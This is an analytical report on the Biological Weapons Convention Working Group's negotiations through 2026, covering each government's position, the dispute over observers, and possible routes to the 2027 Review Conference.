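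President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, has promoted AI for verification. But in 2026 his administration's delegates questioned the words "legally-binding", opposed letting outside donors contribute to the cooperation fund and wanted to delete the reference to the Tianjin guidelines. They also opposed language on geographical and gender balance among scientific experts. According to CBW Events, the United States was the only delegation not to join a consensus on that language on 18 August.

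Some American positions predate both administrations, including the refusal to let other countries review US export licences. The newer objections mostly concern parts of the package that other Western governments support. In the exchanges that CBW Events recorded, American delegates objected to particular paragraphs, not to the whole report.

### Other Western governments

European governments want both mechanisms, as well as an official process on verification. The European Union's *Statement on New types of weapons of mass destruction, Transparency in Armaments* (2026), delivered six days before the Ninth Session, calls on governments to strengthen existing treaties instead of duplicating them. The EU, Britain, France, Canada, Kazakhstan and the Philippines help pay for experts from developing countries to attend the talks.

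These governments also have limits on what they will support. In August, Australia, Japan and Spain joined the United States in trying to delete a paragraph that would have let the cooperation mechanism assess refused exports. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute to a fund that excluded the EU.

States have also disagreed over how to fund cooperation. In August 2025 some delegates wanted compulsory contributions to pay for projects, arguing that this would give all states parties a stake in the fund and make its income more predictable. Opponents replied that developing countries would be paying towards their own assistance. The opponents prevailed, though CBW Events does not identify the speakers on either side. A voluntary fund suits donor governments because they can decide each year how much to give.

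### China and India

China usually supports the developing countries on sanctions and cooperation. In August 2025 it delivered a joint statement on science on behalf of Brazil, Pakistan and itself. Its position on investigations is also close to Russia's. In the Russian Federation's *Joint Statement* (2025), 17 governments, including China, Iran, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Niger, supported efforts to strengthen the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged attacks. Russia wants a review of the mechanism's principles and procedures, which Vorontsov said had changed little since 1990. A year later, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), Russia and 17 other countries asked António Guterres for that review.

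This is the closest thing Russia has to a public coalition on biological weapons, but the support has not extended to procedure. None of Russia's usual allies, including its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, publicly endorsed its move in December 2024. In the Working Group, China has mostly defended particular interests, such as a favourable verb for the Tianjin guidelines.

India negotiates on behalf of developing countries and also drafts compromises. It accepted a voluntary cooperation fund but wants the fund to be open to many donors. In August it proposed that any verification arrangement apply to all states parties in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". Meyer has relied on India to find wording on cost-sharing, sanctions and the role of donors. India can speak to both sides about export controls, though it is not neutral on them.

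### The African Group, the non-aligned and the brokers

The non-aligned group is too large and varied to act as one. It includes Iran and Cuba, which press hardest on sanctions, but also many countries that would gain from a cooperation fund even if the text on sanctions were weak. In August 2025 Uganda spoke for the whole group, while South Africa spoke for the African Group on cooperation and science. The group can hardly criticise Iran in a joint statement, so other members may be impatient with Iran's position even if the statement doesn't show it.

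African delegations have been more impatient with procedure and have also pressed for their own place in the new bodies. Niger, which signed the joint statement with Russia, led the effort to strengthen the language on geographical representation.

Pakistan has become the most frequent broker. In February 2026 Meyer gave Pakistan's Husham Ahmed three assignments: the four linked paragraphs on assistance, the role of consensus and, together with Japanese and Kazakh diplomats, the rules of procedure. In August Pakistan led the small group on science. It had already proposed a compromise on money in 2023. Contributions to cooperation would be "voluntary but assessed", meaning that each state would know its suggested share but would not have to pay it. Some delegates liked the predictability, while others worried that states would treat the suggested shares as upper limits.

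Meyer often pairs brokers from different groups, such as Canada with the Philippines, or Norway with India. The pairs have done best where delegations wanted similar things but disagreed about wording. Ahmed's four paragraphs succeeded for this reason, whereas the dispute over consensus is about who should hold power.

### Why have the annual meetings been so short?

The annual Meeting of States Parties has held no substantive debate since 2022, largely because of a dispute over observers. Observers, mainly international and non-governmental organisations, may attend meetings but take no part in decisions. Russia argues that they should not criticise the positions of states parties in official proceedings or documents. According to CBW Events, Russia objected in particular to comments by NATO and the EU.

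In 2023 Russia's objection prevented the meeting from adopting its rules of procedure or programme of work, and governments could only submit their statements in writing. In 2024 delegates expected the same argument, but the immediate problem was that the meeting had no Chair. In 2025 Russia objected again, and after consultations the Chair limited the meeting to procedural matters. Delegations again submitted their statements in writing, and the meeting closed that day with a list of 44 working papers.

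Russia's case has some merit. Observers have not accepted the treaty's obligations, and a government may reasonably ask why a military alliance should be able to accuse it in a meeting of states parties. But the restriction would give Russia little protection, because any NATO member that is a state party could make the same accusation itself. It could also discourage health agencies and independent experts from presenting evidence that embarrasses a government.

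The replies in December 2025 were mostly about the harm the dispute was causing. CBW Events reports that Côte d'Ivoire expressed strong disappointment that procedure was preventing debate on important issues, and that other delegations supported its statement. South Africa, speaking for the African states parties, warned that the lack of substantive discussion could reduce confidence in the treaty. Several delegations thought the Chair should have consulted more widely, though they accepted that this might not have changed the result.

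Russia also raised the objection at the opening of the Working Group's sessions in 2024, but those sessions went ahead. This is possibly because the group uses rules that states adopted in 2022, while each annual meeting has to adopt its own.

The dispute also extends beyond biological weapons. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that an argument over observers' rights disrupted another Geneva conference in November 2026. The dispute therefore stems partly from Russia's wider relations with Western governments, which the Working Group cannot repair.

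### Are two countries blocking a willing majority?

Guthrie tested this claim in February 2026, in personal reflections on why "just a few delegations" seemed to be holding up progress. The vast majority of the delegates he had spoken to supported the overall package. None thought it mostly favoured their own country, and all could name something they disliked but would accept as part of a deal.

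This evidence is useful, but it comes from private conversations, and a delegate who plans to object may not say so. By August the mood was less generous. Guthrie found delegates in several regions who felt they had already conceded a lot and that others should now make concessions. He cautioned that he had spoken to a "slightly random selection" of delegations, some of which were reluctant to say much.

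In this section, a government "blocks" when it refuses a decision and offers no realistic terms for accepting it, "bargains" when it withholds agreement to get something in return, and "delays" when it uses up time without blocking or bargaining. The table applies these terms to some of the main episodes, based on public evidence.

| Episode | What happened | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Russia stopped the early adoption of the two mechanisms | Blocking |
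| Annual meeting, December 2025 | Russia objected to the terms for observers | Blocking |
| 17 August 2026 | Several delegations refused text they had accepted informally | Delay, for reasons that are partly unknown |
| 18 August 2026 | Russia held back science paragraphs until the United States accepted one on verification | Bargaining |
| August 2026 | Iran and exporting countries negotiated over sanctions and refused exports | Bargaining on both sides |
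| August 2026 | The United States opposed outside donors to the cooperation fund | Blocking one paragraph so far |

Russia has delayed the group more than any other state. Its two objections prevented an agreement that might have been within reach and deprived states parties of a year's debate. Iran's dispute over sanctions is different because the exporting countries have been just as firm as Iran.

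At least three governments, along with several exporting countries, have to change their positions before the group can adopt its report. Even if Russia and Iran withdrew all their objections, the United States would still oppose outside donors and the language on representation, and would still have questions about legally binding measures. If only the United States gave way, the disputes over sanctions and the powers of the annual meeting would remain.

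Russia says in its defence that it wants binding verification and the United States does not. The American objections of 2026 partly support this. But Iran also demands binding verification, and Vorontsov himself said that an "overwhelming majority" of states parties agreed. Russia's action in December 2024 did not bring verification closer, because it also stopped the plan for the science mechanism to advise on verification measures.

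Outsiders cannot see the instructions that would settle these questions, because ministries do not publish their final negotiating limits and the small groups meet in private. A government that dislikes a proposal can stay silent while another takes the blame for opposing it. If Russia and Iran are shielding others in this way, that may become clear only if they drop an objection and another state takes it up.

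### Delays that nobody intended

Some of the lost time has more ordinary causes. The diplomats who cover the Biological Weapons Convention often cover other treaties too. In August 2025, many left the Working Group's plenary to help colleagues in talks on plastic pollution. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, scheduled for 27 April to 22 May 2026, took up much of the time between the February and August sessions.

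Staff turnover makes this worse, because new delegates inherit written positions but may not know why their predecessors adopted them. Guthrie thought some of the resistance in February came from the "inertia of past positions".

Delegations also slow the talks when they lack instructions, which is easy to mistake for resistance. In February France had to wait for approval of the four linked paragraphs, even though they included a database it had helped propose. The Chair also caused trouble that week by circulating a text on the science mechanism that seemed hastily compiled and lacked key parts. He explained that afternoon that he had meant it only to guide discussion.

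These problems help explain why the group needed so many sessions to agree on uncontroversial text, but they explain much less about the remaining disputes. In February Meyer said that much of the open text reflected political choices and no longer needed clarification. Better instructions could let delegates state their governments' positions on sanctions or consensus more quickly, but the governments would still have to change those positions.

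## What routes lead from the draft report to the 2027 Review Conference?

By the simplest route, the Working Group adopts its report by consensus, and the Tenth Review Conference then turns the recommendations into decisions in 2027. When the group's Tenth Session opened on 7 December 2026, delegates were still seeking agreement on the report, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

UNODA scheduled six hours of meetings a day for five days in the Tempus Building, a temporary structure at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. The venue could make the work harder. In August delegates met in the Assembly Hall, which had several small meeting rooms one floor below. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), this made the small groups more effective than they would have been in the Tempus Building. Guthrie adds that final compromises come only when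 time is very short, but that some negotiations have failed because too much work was left for the last days.

### Where the text stood

The table shows where matters stood when the August session closed, based on CBW Events and a United Nations transcript of the last meeting. Several facilitators planned to continue consultations, so delegates may have informally settled more issues before December.

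| Item | Status | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence-building measures** | Agreed *ad referendum* | Nothing |
| **Database and portal for offers of help** | Agreed *ad referendum* | Nothing |
| **Education and awareness** | Agreed *ad referendum* | Nothing |
| **Verification working group** | Partly agreed | Legal status of future measures; how the group decides |
| **Science mechanism** | Partly agreed | Criteria for choosing experts; observers; use of consensus |
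| **Cooperation mechanism** | Partly agreed | What the Advisory Group discusses and reports |
| **Cooperation fund** | Partly agreed | Who may donate; whether donors may attend meetings |
| **Transfers and sanctions** | Partly agreed | One subparagraph on transfers; review of refused exports |
| **Larger Implementation Support Unit** | Partly agreed | Number of staff |
| **Tianjin guidelines** | Open | Whether to mention them, and with which verb |
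| **Consensus in the new bodies** | Open | Which decisions require it |
| **Role of the annual meeting** | Open | Whether it may take substantive decisions |

The disputes over consensus and the annual meeting affect nearly every body the report would create. Meyer kept both issues out of the plenary in August, so delegates had made little visible progress on them when the final session began.

### Adoption by the group, then by the conference

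If no state objects to the report by 11 December, states parties can take it up at their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December. That meeting also has to set the dates of the Review Conference, which must take place no later than 2027. Guthrie noted in December 2025 that an adopted report would have created considerable pressure for a substantive annual meeting. Adoption now would put the same pressure on Russia, whose objection to the terms for observers has prevented such meetings since 2023. States parties should be able to choose the conference dates even without a debate, since they agreed on meeting dates in 2024.

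A Preparatory Committee would then meet before the 2027 conference. The conference would receive the report "for consideration and any further action", so it would not have to accept any of it. A government could reopen a paragraph that its diplomats had accepted in December, although others would probably respond by reopening paragraphs they disliked. The Working Group's October 2025 text presents the cooperation mechanism as a complete conference decision, with the rules for its programme, steering group and fund attached, so that the conference would have less to redraft.

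The 2027 conference would have to divide its time between the report and the review of the treaty. According to the 2022 conference's final document, the main committee spent 11 meetings going through the treaty article by article and still failed to reach consensus. The conference adopted its decisions anyway, without a declaration. It could adopt the report the same way in 2027 if another quarrel over Ukraine or military laboratories made a declaration impossible, but only if every government again agreed to separate the decisions from the declaration.

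The verification group could start first, because it needs only dates, money and a chair. The present Working Group first met three months after the 2022 conference closed on 16 December. Cooperation projects would take longer. If the conference met in late 2027, the Steering Group could spend 2028 writing application rules and assessing proposals, and the annual meeting could approve the first projects that December. The fund would probably make its first payments in 2029.

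### Why some measures could wait until 2032

That timetable assumes that the 2027 conference both creates the new bodies and chooses their members. Under the October draft, only a Review Conference can agree on the members of the cooperation Steering Group. If the conference created the group but ran out of time to choose its members, the seats could stay empty until the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. The science mechanism's Reporting Committee has the same problem. Meyer warned delegates about such delays when he opened the August session.

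The fund has a similar difficulty. The October draft contains a request for the conference president to hold a pledging conference in consultation with the chair of the Steering Group. There would be no Steering Group in 2027, so the president would have to approach donors alone, before the conference had agreed that the fund should exist.

States parties could avoid most of the delay by preparing during 2027. Governments could volunteer for the Steering Group and nominate scientists before the conference opens, and the support unit could draft a budget for the first years. The president could then present the names, the budget and the decisions together. Early nominations would lapse if the conference did not create the mechanisms, so they would not commit governments that have doubts about them.

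Leaving empty seats for the next annual meeting to fill would probably meet resistance, so it is safer to have the names ready.

### A shorter or unfinished report

If delegates cannot settle everything by 11 December, they could adopt a report without the disputed passages. The 2022 mandate calls for a report with conclusions and recommendations, but does not expressly require the group to resolve every dispute. Every state would still have to accept the shorter version. Iran has asked for a comprehensive report, and Russia argued in 2024 that the group had to complete its other work before recommending the mechanisms.

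Cutting text could also undo agreement on the rest, since the green paragraphs are agreed only provisionally. A state that had accepted new work on annual reports in the hope of a cooperation fund could withdraw its agreement if the fund were cut.

If delegates cut the sentence on the Tianjin guidelines, China would dislike the loss, but every new body could work without it. Removing "by consensus" would be riskier because the new bodies might then have to rely on the Review Conference's rules, and governments could resume the argument at each body's first meeting. If delegates cut the fund, many developing countries would lose one of their main reasons to support the package.

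The group could instead adopt the report with some passages still in brackets and ask the Review Conference to choose between the versions. This would preserve the rest of the bargain and give governments most of a year to reconsider. It seems the best of the incomplete outcomes, provided the brackets are few. The conference could still create the new bodies in 2027, but it would have to resolve the hardest disputes under the same practice of consensus, alongside its other work.

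### A Chair's text without agreement

If the group adopts no recommendations, Meyer could send the last draft to the Review Conference on his own responsibility. Brazil or any other state party could also submit it as a working paper without anyone else's consent. Alternatively, delegates could list the last draft in a procedural report in December. The procedural report they adopted on 21 August listed every numbered revision from that week, although none had been agreed, including Rev.7, which the support unit had not yet circulated.

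If the Working Group ended with a chair's text but no agreed report, the draft's wording would survive, but the green text would no longer be provisionally agreed, and no government could accuse another of going back on its word. The conference could still use the draft as a starting point and adopt parts of it by consensus, and those parts could start as soon as they would have under an agreed report. But it would have three weeks for a negotiation that the Working Group had failed to finish in sixty days. The protocol talks of 2001, which also ended with a chair's text and no agreed report, are a discouraging precedent.

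### More time for the group

The 2022 conference gave the Working Group meeting days only until 2026, and approved cost estimates for the same period. More sessions in 2027 would need a new decision and new money, since the UN does not hold such meetings until it has the funds. The annual meeting of 14 to 16 December would be the obvious place to decide, because it manages the current programme. But a government could argue that adding days changes what the 2022 conference decided.

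States parties have made changes of this kind before. The 2016 Review Conference decided that the next one should take place no later than 2021. An annual meeting moved it to August 2022 because of the pandemic, "exceptionally and without setting a precedent", and the Preparatory Committee later moved it to November. These decisions suggest that states parties can adjust a conference's instructions between conferences if nobody objects. However, a missed deadline is a weaker reason for a change than a pandemic, and a government that wanted the talks to end could refuse to agree.

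A few extra days of meetings in early 2027 would not delay the new bodies, because the Review Conference could still adopt the report that year. Delegates could keep their provisional agreements, although every additional session would give governments another chance to reopen them. Delegates could also negotiate informally, or alongside the Preparatory Committee, without extending the group's mandate.

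The Review Conference could instead renew the group for another cycle. In that case its recommendations might wait until 2032, unless states parties called a Special Conference. Guthrie doubts that many governments would want to give four more years of resources to a process that might not be productive.

### A Special Conference

A Special Conference remains possible, although the plan to hold one in 2025 failed. At least 95 of the 189 states parties would have to request it. The October draft leaves the choice open by referring to a "[Special/Review] Conference" in its decision on cooperation. A Special Conference would in practice decide by consensus, so delegates could reopen the text there, as they could at a Review Conference.

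If an early Special Conference created the science mechanism in spring 2027, the Review Group could choose a chair in time to prepare a list of Reporting Committee members for the Review Conference to approve late that year. The committee could then begin work in 2028.

This schedule is probably too tight. Both the Special Conference and an early meeting of the Review Group would need funding. The only previous Special Conference, in September 1994, met a year after VEREX had finished its report. With a similar delay, a Special Conference would meet at about the same time as the Review Conference and save no time.

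A Special Conference might be more useful after the 2027 Review Conference. If the Review Conference failed to complete the mechanisms, a Special Conference in 2028 or 2029 could finish them without waiting until 2032.

### A vote

Unlike the Working Group, the Review Conference could vote as a last resort, though no Review Conference has ever voted on a matter of substance. Such a vote would probably require two-thirds of the states present and voting, the usual threshold at disarmament treaty conferences. The 2022 conference had 137 participating delegations. If the same number voted in 2027, the measures would need 92 votes.

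Supporters might find those votes, since most delegations broadly favour the draft's direction. But a government that supports the package may still not want to impose it on others.

A vote would let supporters amend any part of the text, and the new bodies could start as soon as they would under consensus. But an outvoted government might later refuse to nominate experts or pay its share of the costs. The science mechanism could work without a Russian expert, for example, but losing the American contribution would cut the regular budget by 22 per cent.

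Western governments also have reason to be careful about setting a precedent for voting, because even if they won a vote on science, they might lose a later one on cooperation. The non-aligned group contains roughly two-thirds of all states parties. If its members voted together, which is far from certain, they might be able to pass a paragraph on sanctions or refused exports over Western objections.

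### What if the process collapses?

In his farewell to the group on 21 August, Leonardo Bencini said he was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said years of work might then have been in vain, and states would not repeat it.

Bencini said he hoped the warning would make delegations more flexible, and he may have exaggerated how much would be lost. The drafts would survive, and governments could use them later. His point about political will is harder to dismiss, because Guthrie also doubted that states parties would fund another long process. The Review Conference would still meet in 2027, and would also have to renew the support unit's mandate, which expires that year.

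Guthrie reports that some delegates, though not whole delegations, have begun to ask whether another forum would be better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. Because the Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, its parties could work on investigating alleged attacks and on the scientific advice that investigators need. The Protocol has no equivalent to Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance a science mechanism against a cooperation mechanism.

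That would remove one of the main obstacles in the present talks, but it would have serious drawbacks. Work under a treaty that bans only use would not help to find a secret programme before an attack. Developing countries would lose the proposed cooperation fund and might see little reason to take part. The Protocol also has no secretariat or regular meetings, and its parties would have to agree on how to take decisions. Russia, Iran and the United States all belong to it, so their disagreements would continue there.

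Investigations are the strongest argument for using the Protocol, but the UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism for them. Governments could strengthen its laboratories and train more experts without starting a new negotiation. A group of willing states could also pay for an independent science panel, building on the trial meeting that experts held in Trieste in 2024. The panel could start within months and would not need other states' consent. Every government could read its reports, but those that had not helped to choose the experts could more easily dismiss them.
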